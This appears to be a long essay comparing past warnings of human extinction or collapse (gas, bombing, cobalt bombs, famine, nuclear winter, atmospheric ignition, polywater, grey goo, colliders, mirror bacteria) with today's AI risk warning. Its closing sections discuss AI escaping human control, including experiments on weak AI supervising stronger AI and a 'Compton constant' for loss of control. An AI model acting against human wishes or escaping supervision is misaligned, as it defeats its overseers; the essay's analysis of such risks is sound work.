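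Gas turned out differently. Harper notes that armies did not use chemical weapons on European battlefields in the Second World War, and he points to the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which banned the use of chemical and biological weapons. The treaty may deserve less credit than he suggests. Baldwin noticed that governments were teaching civilians to survive gas attacks despite the Protocol. Italy ratified it and then used gas in Ethiopia, against an army that could not respond with gas, so the fear of retaliation probably mattered more. Either way, people limited the harm by choosing not to use a weapon that would have worked.

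### Machines that wear people out or replace them

A few interwar writers feared machinery in general. The most ambitious was the detective novelist R. Austin Freeman, who wrote in *Social Decay and Regeneration* (1921) of the "independent and uncontrollable character of Mechanism" and of "threatened racial extinction". The psychologist Havelock Ellis, who introduced the book, summed up its message as man becoming the slave of the machine.

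Freeman argued that when machines take over the work of muscles, the muscles waste away and the rest of the body then declines, including the mind. He compared societies to colonies of microbes and argued that both produce "anti-bodies" that can destroy them. He named four in societies: mechanism, collectivism, overpopulation and the survival of people he called unfit. His evidence included death rates from 1896, which averaged 23.5 per thousand in six Lancashire factory towns and 9.3 in six rural ones. But infection, bad housing and dirty water killed many people in factory towns, and public health measures could deal with those without removing machines. The death rate in England and Wales is now about what it was in Freeman's rural towns, although the population is much older and uses far more machinery.

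Freeman mostly used "extinction" to mean that the supposedly unfit would outbreed the fit, and he proposed that the fit form a league and marry among themselves. His claim closely resembled the idea of race suicide, with machines among the causes. Others made similar claims without blaming machines. *Elites Against Extinction* (Harper, 2021) reports that the biologist Julian Huxley warned in 1936 that "humanity will gradually destroy itself" unless people widely adopted eugenics. Huxley was a respected scientist, and his extinction claim was wrong.

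Haldane and the philosopher F. C. S. Schiller worried about both war and heredity. Their fear of new weapons turned out to have a real basis, while their fear of hereditary decline rested on bad biology. That they held both fears supports the sceptic's suspicion that some people are inclined to expect the end, whatever the subject. But knowing about this inclination would not have helped a reader in 1925 decide which fear to take seriously.

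Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), in which artificial workers rise up and exterminate humanity, combined a loss-of-control claim with an extinction claim. It was fiction, so we shouldn't count it as an alarm, but at least one person took it as a warning. Harper describes a Japanese biology professor, Makoto Nishimura, who was so disturbed by the play in 1923 that he set out to build benevolent robots. Churchill wrote in a later essay that it would be better to halt material progress than "to be mastered by our own apparatus". Neither the play nor the essay led to a public campaign against machines.

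### Cobalt bombs and fallout

In February 1950 the physicist Leo Szilard, who had first conceived of the nuclear chain reaction, described on American radio how a hydrogen bomb might kill everyone. Neutrons from the explosion would make an ordinary metal casing radioactive. Cobalt became the standard example because cobalt-60 takes about five years to lose half its radioactivity. Ordinary fallout loses most of its radioactivity within days, often before it has travelled far, but cobalt dust would stay dangerous long enough for the wind to carry it around the world. Szilard meant this as a warning about where the arms race was heading.

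Landau-Taylor rejects the idea because weather spreads fallout so unevenly that covering the whole globe is effectively impossible. This is a strong objection to the claim that everyone would die, since an attacker would have to deliver a lethal dose even to the places that received the least dust. He adds that nobody ever built a cobalt bomb, which removes the immediate danger but also leaves Szilard's claim untested.

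People also feared fallout from hydrogen bombs without cobalt. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat outside the declared danger zone. The following year Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein issued a manifesto, signed mostly by eminent scientists, which warned that a war with hydrogen bombs "might possibly put an end to the human race". The manifesto is probably the closest precedent for the *Statement on AI Risk*, published sixty-eight years later, because in it experts publicly warned that an existing technology could cause human extinction.

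Later research weakened one part of the claim. A 1975 study by the US National Academy of Sciences concluded that humanity would probably survive the worldwide effects of a 10,000-megaton nuclear war. Fallout could still kill enormous numbers of people downwind of the targets. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain limited the harm from test fallout by agreeing in 1963 to stop testing in the atmosphere, and most of their later tests took place underground.

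Some physicists had earlier feared that a single bomb might ignite the atmosphere, but that would have been an accident rather than a result of war.

### Famine, scarcity and pollution

In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s, whatever emergency programmes governments began. He argued that the population was growing faster than the food supply. His figure was a modest share of the 3.5 billion people then alive, but Landau-Taylor describes the wider theory he popularised as one of mass starvation and collapse, so it belongs with the collapse claims.

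Famines in Bangladesh, Ethiopia and elsewhere killed a great many people in the 1970s, but nowhere near the hundreds of millions predicted. In CSIS's *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, James Lewis recalls past predictions that an age of famine was coming and that the Earth could not sustain four billion people. The Earth now has eight billion people, and Lewis says that we live in an age of obesity.

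Ehrlich had identified a real problem, and many more people would have gone hungry if plant breeders had not developed wheat and rice that yielded far more grain. But his forecast was still wrong, because he had specifically said that no programme could prevent the famines, and farmers in India and Pakistan were already planting the new wheat when his book appeared. The mistake also did harm, as the fear of overpopulation helped to justify India's sterilization campaign of 1976, in which officials coerced many of the millions of men who had the operation.

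Ehrlich later bet on a related claim, that growth would make raw materials scarce. In 1980 he wagered with the economist Julian Simon that five metals would cost more in ten years, after inflation. All five became cheaper, and Ehrlich paid. He lost fairly, but the bet was a weak test of the theory, because metal prices change for many reasons and he would have won in some other decades.

*The Limits to Growth* (1972), a study by a team of computer modellers, warned of both scarcity and pollution. The modellers expected growth to reach its limits within a hundred years, so their deadline is still decades away. Landau-Taylor counts the pollution forecast among the failures because, he argues, industry proved able to solve the problem. He lists air scrubbers, better landfills, substitutes for chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and laws that most wealthy countries passed in the 1970s. But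 people took these measures because they were worried, and the forecast described what would happen if industry went on as before. Pollution is therefore a good example of a harm that people limited by acting, though only in some places, as smog still settles over Delhi and Lahore every winter.

### Nuclear winter

The theory of nuclear winter described how a weapon could kill people on the other side of the world, a mechanism that the panics over consumer technology lacked. At the end of 1983 five scientists, including the astronomer Carl Sagan, published the first detailed calculation of the effect. Warheads would set cities on fire, filling the air with soot. The soot would absorb sunlight, warm the air around it and rise above the clouds, where rain could not wash it out. It would then shade the ground for months or longer, lowering temperatures and causing harvests to fail in countries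 that had taken no part in the war.

A companion paper on the biological effects, with Ehrlich as lead author, concluded that human extinction after a large war "cannot be excluded". So the scientists thought collapse likely and extinction possible. In 1986 the climate scientists Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider used a more realistic model of the atmosphere, found much milder cooling, and judged the most apocalyptic conclusions extremely improbable.

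Landau-Taylor goes further than they did, saying that activist scientists invented the models to frighten world leaders and that the models "have not held up well to empirical verification". One of his two examples is from 1991, when the Iraqi army set fire to hundreds of Kuwaiti oil wells and the smoke did not rise into the stratosphere. This is a fair point against Sagan, who had warned that it might rise high enough to disrupt farming in South Asia and later admitted his mistake. However, separate well fires in a desert are a poor stand-in for a burning city, where many fires can merge into a firestorm with a much stronger updraught.

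His second example is the smoke from the Canadian wildfires of 2017, which he says dissipated much faster than the models predicted. Pengfei Yu and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2019 that the smoke disappeared about 40 percent sooner than a standard model predicted, because chemical reactions destroyed the organic material in it. But they also found that it first rose from 12 to 23 kilometres within two months because its soot absorbed sunlight, as the theory of nuclear winter requires. The event therefore supported the claim that soot rises but weakened the claim about how long smoke stays up.

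Researchers still disagree about how severe a nuclear winter would be. A team at Los Alamos National Laboratory calculated in 2018 that a limited war between India and Pakistan would put too little soot into the stratosphere to change the climate much. Supporters of the nuclear winter theory objected that the team had assumed too little fuel on the ground. In 2022 Lili Xia and colleagues estimated that a war between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion people, mostly through famine. They assumed that the war would put 150 million tonnes of soot into the stratosphere, an amount that the theory's critics doubt.

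*Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a US National Academies study requested by Congress, examined the whole chain of causes. The committee reported large uncertainties along it, including how much would burn and how high the smoke would rise, and called for better data and comparisons between models. Its findings support neither the confidence of 1983 nor Landau-Taylor's dismissal. He is right that few experts now expect a nuclear war to kill everyone. But a war that caused famine on several continents would be a collapse by any ordinary standard, and the weapons that could cause one still exist.

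### Wrong, averted or still present

| Warning | Kind of claim | Was it put to the test? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| New weapons will exterminate mankind (Churchill, 1924) | Extinction, and in places collapse | Only partly; the armies held back many of the weapons | Still present |
| Bombing will wipe out European civilization (Baldwin, 1932) | Collapse | Yes, from 1939 to 1945 | Wrong |
| Machines and the survival of the unfit will ruin the race (Freeman, 1921) | Extinction of a group, with loss of control | Yes; machines spread and health improved | Wrong |
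| Cobalt bombs will poison the Earth (Szilard, 1950) | Extinction | No; nobody built one | Probably wrong that it would kill everyone |
| Hydrogen bombs may end the human race (Russell and Einstein, 1955) | Extinction | No | Still present as a danger of collapse |
| Famine will kill hundreds of millions (Ehrlich, 1968) | Close to collapse | Yes; the deadline passed | Wrong, though better crops helped |
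| Pollution will make the world uninhabitable (1970s) | Collapse | No; governments and firms changed course | Limited by action, in wealthy countries |
| War will bring on a nuclear winter (from 1983) | Collapse, possibly extinction | No | Still present, and its size is in dispute |

The table lists three claims that were clearly wrong, which supports the sceptic. Two are about collapse or something close to it, and the third is about a group of people rather than the whole species. None of the extinction claims about weapons has been tested, because they all concern the effects of a war that hasn't happened. The lack of such a war is some evidence about how likely one is, but not about how many people it would kill.

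The absence of a full-scale nuclear war so far is weaker evidence that the danger was small than it may seem. Suppose the chance of such a war had been 1 percent a year since 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb. The chance of reaching 2026 without one would be 0.99 to the 77th power, or about 46 percent. Governments also reduced the danger by cutting the number of warheads in the world from about 70,000 in 1986 to roughly 12,000.

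Lewis's list of failed predictions includes a case that doesn't belong on it. He calls AI the latest in a series of panics, "all of which have proven to be wrong", but in the next paragraph says that global nuclear war posed a real existential threat. He treats it as the one exception and the model for later, imaginary catastrophes. That exception matters because there are few extinction warnings, and this one has the most scientific support. The list has other weak entries, such as a warning that the next pandemic would kill tens of millions, which he counts as a failure because Covid-19 killed 7 million. That is roughly the number of deaths that governments reported. The World Health Organization estimated about 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021 alone, so the warning was much closer to correct than he allows.

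### Panics that return and alarms that fade

Harper thinks fear of extinction comes in waves. In his 2024 essay, an "extinction panic" is a brief, intense period of pessimism about humanity's future. Rapid changes in science, technology and politics set it off, and it fades as people get used to them. He sees one in the 1920s and another now. He argues that these are often elite panics, spread by prominent people who fear for their own position.

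Harper calls a fear of extinction a panic when it includes the belief that humanity is too wicked or selfish to save itself, so an extinction panic, unlike a technology panic, can be about a real danger. He says that the nuclear fears of the Cold War "were grounded in all-too-real threats", unlike the famine fears of the 1960s and 1970s, which he blames on experts. He objects to fatalism because it discourages people from acting.

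This fits some of his examples better than others. Wells described the slide towards ruin as unstoppable. But Churchill, whom Harper presents as a fatalist, called the exhaustion after the First World War a final chance to avert "a general doom" and urged every nation to support the League of Nations. The *Statement on AI Risk* fits even less well, since it calls for people to reduce the danger. So Harper's history is a reason to distrust resignation, but it helps little in judging whether a danger is real.

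Landau-Taylor makes a more direct case against the AI warning. He says that popular predictions of a technological apocalypse have followed much the same course since 1918:

1. Intellectuals describe something that would destroy civilization if it went to the furthest conceivable extreme. Their reasoning is usually sound, given their assumptions.
2. Some of them paint a vivid picture of how this could happen within a decade or two, with looser arguments. The careful ones state their caveats.
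3. Activists, journalists and novelists spread the picture and drop the caveats, while the experts' names lend it authority.
4. After about twenty or thirty years, the predictions have not come true and most people lose interest, although nobody has refuted the original argument.

In his view, the mistake is the leap from "possible in principle" to "happening soon". He places AI early in this course. People had imagined machines replacing humanity for a century, he says, and today's warners added the claim that such machines are close. Their core thinkers still hedge, as he thinks the careful ones always do, and the fear has only recently reached the public.

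The twenty or thirty years do not fit his own cases very well. The interwar fear began in 1918 and did not fade when war came in 1939. By his account, the war made the doomsayers feel vindicated, and their fear passed to the atomic bomb. He gives the fear of global irradiation "a decade or two". Public fear of nuclear winter began in 1983 and, he says, faded mostly because the Cold War ended, about eight years later. Fear of climate catastrophe began in the late 1980s and was still strong more than thirty years later, in 2021. If we count fear of nuclear weapons as one alarm instead of two, it lasted from 1945 to about 1991, or forty-six years. The length of a wave seems to depend on events as much as on boredom.

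The interwar warnings also lacked the leap to "soon". Churchill called the danger a "still distant tempest", and Baldwin did not expect another great war "just yet". Landau-Taylor writes that people after 1918 feared an unknown technology at an unknowable date, though he later says that the same leap occurred in every case. That later claim fits Ehrlich, who gave a timeframe of a decade, much better than it fits Baldwin.

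A more serious problem is that a true warning could follow the same course. In 1974 two chemists correctly calculated that the gases in spray cans and refrigerators could destroy the ozone layer. The press spread the alarm, governments agreed in 1987 to phase the gases out, and most people stopped thinking about the subject, so the alarm rose and faded much as Landau-Taylor describes.

Still, Landau-Taylor's essay gives sceptics an argument that the history of panics over coffee and comics does not. If Western culture has wanted stories of technological apocalypse since 1918, that demand could produce claims of extinction and collapse whether or not a technology is dangerous, and the false-alarm rate for such claims would be higher than the scares over consumer goods suggest. This argument survives the objection that past panics concerned a different harm, because his cases include claims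 on the same scale as the AI warning. However, he offers little evidence for the demand beyond the alarms themselves, and some of those were responses to weapons that could have done much of what people feared. He also concedes that technology has become more destructive since 1918 and that each new prediction should be judged on its technical merits.

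## Warnings that a runaway accident would destroy everyone

Specialists have examined a handful of extinction warnings on their technical merits, as Landau-Taylor recommends. Most of these warnings were about accidents, not wars. In each accident, a single careless laboratory starts a process that feeds on ordinary air, water or living things, and nobody can stop it. These warnings are closer in form to the AI warning than warnings about novels or bombers are, so how specialists dealt with them matters for the comparison.

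### Igniting the atmosphere

In 1942 about eight physicists met at Berkeley to plan the atomic bomb, and one of them, Edward Teller, asked what an explosion would do to the air. Air is mostly nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei that collide hard enough can fuse and release energy. If that energy made neighbouring nuclei fuse too, the reaction might spread through the whole atmosphere.

Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* includes a 1991 interview with Hans Bethe, who was in the room and later headed the bomb project's theoretical division. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon run the Los Alamos laboratory, was alarmed and went to tell his superior, Arthur Compton. Bethe calculated how often nitrogen nuclei would get close enough to fuse and found the danger "incredibly unlikely". Teller soon agreed, and Emil Konopinski worked on the problem in more detail at Los Alamos.

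Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the full argument in a report of August 1946, a year after the first bomb test. It compares two rates at every temperature:

1. Fusion adds energy to the hot air. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen fuses, so the three physicists assumed that every collision in which the nuclei touched would cause fusion. They also assumed that each fusion would release 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV, a unit for the energy of single particles), which was the most that seemed a realistic danger.
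2. Radiation removes energy. Hot nuclei pass some of their energy to electrons, which give off radiation as they swerve past other particles. Air is so transparent to this radiation that the energy escapes and does not heat the air again.
3. If the gain exceeded the loss at some temperature, that would be the ignition point. If the loss is always larger, the air cools and the reaction dies.

The physicists defined a safety factor as the energy the air would radiate away divided by the energy fusion would supply. It runs into the thousands at lower temperatures and falls as the air gets hotter, reaching a minimum of about 1.6 at a little over 10 MeV, which is more than 100 billion degrees. Even at that temperature, the air would lose more energy than it gained. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes the physicists' summary that the losses "always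 overcompensate the gains due to the reactions".

The factor of 1.6 is small, but no bomb could have heated enough air to test it. Much of the fusion energy would be in fast helium nuclei, which travel about 57 metres through air before they stop, so a smaller fireball would lose energy as they escaped. Heating a ball of air that size to 10 MeV would take the complete fission of at least a thousand tonnes of plutonium, even if all the energy went into the air, whereas the first test bomb fissioned roughly one kilogram.

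The physicists nevertheless concluded that there was a "distant possibility" of some less simple mode of burning, and that further work was highly desirable because the argument was complex and experiments were lacking. Teller had told Enrico Fermi in October 1945 that the risk had been greater at the first test, because the calculations then relied on longer extrapolations from known facts.

The best-known figure for the odds of disaster is probably wrong. According to Horgan, Compton told the novelist Pearl Buck in 1959 that he had approved the test after calculating those odds at slightly under one in three million. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* (2023) instead gives three in a million, about nine times higher, as the limit above which Compton would have stopped the project. Its author, Philip Ball, doubts how much of the interview took place, because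 many of Buck's quotations repeat Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word. Bethe rejected any such figure, saying, "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible."

Bethe was right about the atmosphere, but a calculation has some probability of containing a mistake. The hydrogen bomb test that sickened the Japanese fishermen in 1954 released about 15 megatons instead of the expected 6 or so, because its designers had overlooked a reaction in one form of lithium. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg wrote in 2010 that when an argument gives a tiny probability of disaster, the chance that the argument is flawed may be much larger than that probability.

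Later work made it much less likely that this case was flawed. Experimenters measured nitrogen fusion in the 1970s and found it rarer than the report had assumed. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood of the Livermore weapons laboratory showed that neither the air nor the oceans could sustain such a reaction. An ocean would burn only if it held twenty times as much deuterium, the heavy form of hydrogen, as it does and a 20-million-megaton bomb went off in it.

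People who warn about AI still describe the Trinity test as a reckless gamble. In 2026 a researcher at OpenAI wrote that the Manhattan Project thought it might ignite the oxygen in the atmosphere and ran the test anyway. The worry was about nitrogen, and by the time of the test the physicists who had studied the question no longer thought the atmosphere might ignite. Bethe told Horgan that he was worried that morning about the bomb's initiator, a part he had helped to design.

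### Polywater

In the early 1960s Nikolai Fedyakin, a chemist in the Soviet city of Kostroma, found that water condensing in hair-thin glass tubes formed a dense, thick liquid. Boris Deryagin, who directed a leading Moscow institute, took over the work. He came to believe the liquid was the most stable form of water, so that ordinary water touching it would eventually turn into it. In June 1969 the American chemist Ellis Lippincott and his colleagues reported that its spectrum matched no known substance, and they named it polywater.

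Frank Donahoe, a physicist at Wilkes College in Pennsylvania, reasoned that if polywater was more stable than water, a few particles that escaped from a laboratory would act as seeds, each converting the water around it until no liquid water remained. In a letter to *Nature* in October 1969, quoted in Distillations' *The Rise and Fall of Polywater* (2020), he called polywater "the most dangerous material on earth". All the polywater then in existence would have filled little more than a thimble. Atlas Obscura's *Polywater, the Soviet Scientific Secret That Made the World Gulp* quotes his warning that once the seeds had spread through the soil it would be "too late to do anything". According to Time's *Unnatural Water*, he thought that the Earth could come to resemble Venus.

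Robert Stromberg, one of Lippincott's co-authors, got letters accusing him of destroying the world. But *Polywater*, a review for the Canadian government by Manning, Adams and colleagues (1972), groups Donahoe's letter with "science-fiction stories". It also cites a 1970 reply by the chemist Joel Hildebrand. Polywater supposedly formed where water met silica, the main ingredient of glass and sand. Hildebrand pointed out that water and silica have been in contact for millions of years, so if silica really made polywater, it was hard to see why any ordinary water was left.

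Hildebrand's argument relies on a natural experiment whose result we can already see, and it did not depend on knowing what the liquid in the tubes was. Chemists soon found that out too. Denis Rousseau of Bell Laboratories and a colleague found samples that were 20 to 60 percent sodium, and Rousseau later wrung the sweat from his shirt after a game of handball and got a spectrum like that of polywater. Manning and colleagues tried to make the substance in bulk and concluded that they had mostly made a solution of silicic acid. According to Penny (1990), in *Nothing but a Dirty Film?*, Deryagin conceded in August 1973, though chemists still couldn't explain where all the silica had come from.

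Donahoe had reasoned correctly from the false premise that the substance existed. Respectable laboratories in three countries had vouched for its existence, which should worry anyone who relies on expert support as a sign that a danger is real. But they had not vouched for the danger, and Lippincott himself thought it slight.

### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s, geneticists learned to cut DNA from one species and join it to DNA from another, making what they called recombinant DNA. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues asked him what would happen if the bacteria escaped and infected people. He put off the experiment, and in July 1974 he and ten other scientists asked researchers everywhere to stop certain kinds of recombinant DNA work until they understood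 the risk.

About 150 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 to decide how to resume recombinant DNA research. They matched the precautions to the estimated danger of each experiment. The riskier ones would need both sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. They ruled out some experiments altogether. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health turned these ideas into rules for the research it funded.

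Most of the scientists feared an epidemic, perhaps one that spread cancer. At the very worst, that was a warning of collapse rather than extinction. The biochemist Erwin Chargaff came closest to describing a runaway process when he wrote in 1976 that nobody can recall a new form of life.

Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin then tested the fear by putting the DNA of a mouse virus into *E. coli* and giving the bacteria to mice. This was far less effective at infecting them than the virus itself. Specialists in infectious disease pointed out that the laboratory strain had lost much of what a bacterium needs to live in a human gut, and that gut bacteria had always been exposed to stray DNA from dying cells. The Institutes began to relax the rules in 1978 and 1979. Drug companies now make most of the world's insulin with modified microbes.

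The precautions may therefore have prevented very little. Critics of regulation cite Asilomar for this reason, while its admirers cite it because scientists paused before they knew whether the research was dangerous. Both descriptions are fair. The pause delayed some laboratories by a year or two, and it gave other people time to run the tests that showed it had been longer than necessary. Those tests covered weakened bacteria carrying particular genes, so they provide little evidence about the risk from someone who sets out to engineer a dangerous pathogen.

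### Grey goo

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), a book on nanotechnology, or building things molecule by molecule, the engineer Eric Drexler described a machine that could destroy the living world. He imagined a microscopic device that built a copy of itself in 1,000 seconds. After ten hours, or 36 doublings, there would be about 68 billion of them. In less than two days they would outweigh the Earth, if their raw materials had not run out long before. Devices that could feed on plants and animals would have the whole biosphere as raw material. The scenario became known as "grey goo", and Moynihan lists the book as an early hint that nanotechnology could threaten humanity.

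The warning reached a wide public in 2000, when the computer scientist Bill Joy called in *Wired* for scientists to give up some lines of research. The Nobel laureate Richard Smalley argued that molecular assemblers could not exist because their "fingers" would be too fat and too sticky to place individual atoms. Drexler replied that his designs had no such fingers and that the protein factories in every living cell already assemble molecules, but the two men never settled the dispute.

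Robert Freitas, who also worked on nanotechnology, assumed in 2000 that the machines could be built and calculated how fast they could spread. Because rearranging molecules gives off heat, replicators that spread faster would run hotter and be detected sooner. He estimated that replicators slow enough to warm the planet by only about 4°C would need some 20 months to consume the biosphere. Like the nitrogen calculation, his tracks energy through the process, but it only estimates how long people would have to respond instead of showing that no response would be needed.

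Bacteria offer a partial natural experiment. They are self-copying machines of about the right size, and they have competed for the Earth's materials for more than three billion years without consuming everything. That is some comfort, though a designed machine might use materials or energy in ways that evolution never found.

By 2004 Drexler thought the image had done harm. He and Chris Phoenix argued that a molecular factory would have no reason to contain free-roaming replicators, and that somebody would have to build such a replicator deliberately. The alarm faded without being refuted, mostly because nobody could build the machine.

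### Particle colliders

Particle colliders smash atomic nuclei or protons together at nearly the speed of light. In 1999, as Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York prepared to start its Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a letter writer asked in *Scientific American* whether it might create a black hole. The physicist Frank Wilczek replied that it would not, but mentioned a speculation that it might produce a strangelet, a hypothetical lump of matter containing strange quarks that could convert every nucleus it touched into strange matter. Newspapers took up the story, and Brookhaven's director asked Wilczek and three other physicists to review the dangers. They considered black holes, strangelets and a collapse of empty space into a lower energy state that would spread at the speed of light, and dismissed all three.

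The same fears returned in 2008, before CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, started its more powerful Large Hadron Collider. A man in Hawaii with a background in nuclear medicine sued to stop it, and a judge dismissed the case. CERN published a review, mostly by its own theorists, which relied heavily on cosmic rays:

1. Cosmic rays are protons and nuclei from space that strike the Earth all the time, some with much more energy than any collider can supply.
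2. In a collider two beams meet head-on, so all their energy goes into the collision. A cosmic ray hits a particle that is nearly at rest, and most of its energy just carries the debris forward. To match the collider's maximum of 14 trillion electronvolts, a cosmic-ray proton needs about 10^17 electronvolts, roughly 15,000 times the energy of a proton in the collider's beams.
3. About 3 × 10^22 cosmic rays with at least that energy have hit the Earth since it formed. The collider's planned programme came to about 10^17 collisions. Dividing one by the other, nature has already run the experiment on the Earth some 300,000 times.
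4. The Earth is still here, so collisions of this kind do not destroy planets.

Step 4 has a gap. Debris from a cosmic ray moves at nearly the speed of light, so a tiny black hole made this way might pass straight through the Earth before swallowing anything. Two beams that meet head-on could produce one slow enough for the Earth's gravity to hold. Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano closed the gap in 2008 by considering white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop even a fast black hole. Astronomers can see white dwarfs more than a billion years old, and any black hole able to destroy the Earth in a time that mattered would have destroyed those stars long ago.

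The stars are also better evidence than the Earth because astronomers would still be around to notice if white dwarfs were missing. Brookhaven's reviewers had made a similar argument about strangelets using the Moon, whose surface has no air to shield it from heavy cosmic rays. In separate work, Arnon Dar, Alvaro De Rújula and Ulrich Heinz used the rate at which stars explode to put the chance of a strangelet disaster below 1 in 50 million.

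Most physicists expected any tiny black hole the collider made to evaporate at once, as Stephen Hawking had predicted, but the argument from the stars works even if Hawking was wrong. The collider has now run safely for well over a decade, which adds very little to the evidence from the stars.

### Mirror bacteria

The most recent of these warnings was about mirror-image bacteria, and it came from people who might have built them. Many molecules of life come in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, and living things use only one of each. Natural proteins consist of left-handed amino acids, and DNA contains right-handed sugars. Chemists can already make mirror-image proteins and short stretches of mirror-image DNA, and some hoped eventually to assemble a whole mirror-image bacterium.

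In December 2024 Kate Adamala and 37 other scientists, including two Nobel laureates, argued in *Science* that nobody should build mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in natural bacteria. Immune systems recognise germs largely by the shapes of their molecules. The enzymes that cut up bacterial proteins so that immune cells can detect them would not bind to the mirror versions. Viruses that kill bacteria could not infect a mirror bacterium, and most microbes that eat bacteria could not digest it. It could live on nutrients that are identical to their mirror images, such as glycerol. The scientists could not rule out that it would spread through many ecosystems and cause fatal infections in a large share of plant and animal species, including humans. They thought building one was at least a decade away.

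Sceptics have answered that mirror bacteria would find little to eat, because most sugars and amino acids in nature have the wrong handedness for them. The original warning covered this objection. Ordinary *E. coli* can grow on nutrients that have no handedness, and an engineer might add the ability to use natural sugars. Nobody has a mirror organism to study, so how well one would grow inside a person is still a guess, and the only safe way to find out is to experiment on its parts.

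Scientists met in Paris and Manchester in 2025 to decide what to restrict. Most agreed that nobody should create a living mirror cell, but they disagreed about research leading up to one, especially on mirror versions of ribosomes, the machines that make proteins. Mirror ribosomes would be useful for making drugs that the body breaks down slowly. UNESCO's bioethics committee also recommended a worldwide moratorium on mirror cells that year. These recommendations are not binding, but several people who had been working towards mirror life gave it up before anyone could make it.

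### What closed the cases, and whether AI has it

Specialists settled the atmospheric case because they understood the mechanism well enough to calculate its effects. The same few laws governed nitrogen at every temperature, so Konopinski and his colleagues could exaggerate every uncertain quantity in the dangerous direction and still find that the air would cool. The collider and polywater cases needed less theory because the feared conditions had already occurred in nature without disaster. Mirror bacteria have a plausible mechanism for causing harm, but there is no similar natural evidence about them because, as far as anyone knows, no mirror organism has ever lived. Biologists are therefore debating, without waiting for proof of the danger, whether to refrain from creating them.

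Researchers have described part of the mechanism for a runaway accident with AI. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good suggested that a machine could design better machines, which would design better ones still. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson analysed this in 2025 with reasoning similar to the nitrogen calculation. Better AI software speeds up research on AI software, but each further improvement is harder to find. If the speed-up outweighs the growing difficulty, progress accelerates by itself, and if not, it fades. Published estimates of the ratio of speed-up to difficulty fall on both sides of one, whereas the safety factor for air never fell below 1.6. Runaway progress alone would not kill anyone, so the warning also depends on the claim that very capable systems would act against human wishes, and engineers cannot yet derive a system's behaviour from the way they trained it.

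Some researchers think the question can still be answered. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of today's AI methods, treats safety as ordinary engineering. He has compared demands to solve it now to demands in 1925 for a way to control jet airliners, which nobody had designed yet. On this view, engineers will be able to do the calculation once they have a design, as they did for aircraft. David Dalrymple, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and others proposed in 2024 that developers build AI systems with a mathematical model of the world, a precise definition of harm, and a checker that proves a bound on the chance of harm. This proof would serve the same purpose as the 1946 report. But the model would have to include people and institutions, for which nobody has equations as reliable as those for electrons.

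Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has copied the Manhattan Project more directly. In 2025 he and three students urged companies to calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that a very powerful AI escapes human control. They had weaker AI systems supervise stronger ones in games, such as a debate or a search for a hidden flaw in computer code. When the stronger system was 400 points ahead on a scale like chess ratings, supervision worked about 9 to 52 percent of the time, depending on the game. Tegmark estimates the constant for a race to build such systems at above 90 percent.

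These experiments improve on arguing by analogy because other people can repeat them and find mistakes. Applying results from games to the real world is much harder to justify. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller knew which way their assumptions erred, but nobody knows whether a debating game makes supervision look harder or easier than it will be. Naming the number after Compton is also a strange choice, because Bethe thought Compton's own odds were meaningless.

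AI also lacks a natural experiment. Nature has produced high-energy collisions for billions of years, but it has not produced machines more capable than people. Companies have released many AI systems without a catastrophe, which is good evidence about those systems, but the warning is about more capable ones. Some people who fear AI point to what happened to other animals when humans became more capable than they were. That comparison involves evolved creatures competing for land, and a sceptic can fairly object that AI is different because people build it to serve them.

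Whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere was an open question until Bethe worked on it, so an open question about AI is not evidence of danger. AI differs in that many capable people have worked on the problem for years without agreeing on an answer. The writer who searched for fears of apocalyptic trains also looked for a reassuring review of AI like CERN's, and found that no such consensus existed.

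### Fourteen warnings

The table combines these cases with the earlier ones about weapons and industry. "Never put to the test" means that nobody has built the feared thing or seems close to building it. "Still open" means that the means of harm exist or scientists could plausibly create them, and that specialists have not ruled out the harm.

| Outcome | Warning | Kind of claim | What decided it |
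|---|---|---|---|
| Refuted | Machines will ruin the race (1921) | Extinction of a group, with loss of control | Machines spread and health improved |
| Refuted | Bombing will end European civilization (1932) | Collapse | The Second World War |
| Refuted | An atomic bomb will ignite the air (1942) | Extinction | A calculation, then measurements |
| Refuted | Famine will kill hundreds of millions (1968) | Close to collapse | The deadline passed |
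| Refuted | Polywater will convert the oceans (1969) | Extinction | A natural experiment and chemical analysis |
| Refuted | Colliders will destroy the Earth (1999 and 2008) | Extinction | Cosmic rays and old stars |
| Limited by action | Pollution will make the world uninhabitable (1970s) | Collapse | Laws and cleaner industry, in wealthy countries |
| Limited by action | Recombinant bacteria will cause epidemics (1974) | Social harm, at worst collapse | Safety rules, then tests that found little danger |
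| Never put to the test | Cobalt bombs will poison the Earth (1950) | Extinction | Nobody built one |
| Never put to the test | Grey goo will eat the biosphere (1986) | Extinction | Nobody knows how to build it |
| Still open | New weapons will exterminate mankind (1924) | Extinction, and in places collapse | Nothing yet |
| Still open | Hydrogen bombs may end the human race (1955) | Extinction | Nothing yet; collapse is the likelier danger |
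| Still open | War will bring on a nuclear winter (1983) | Collapse, possibly extinction | Nothing yet; its size is in dispute |
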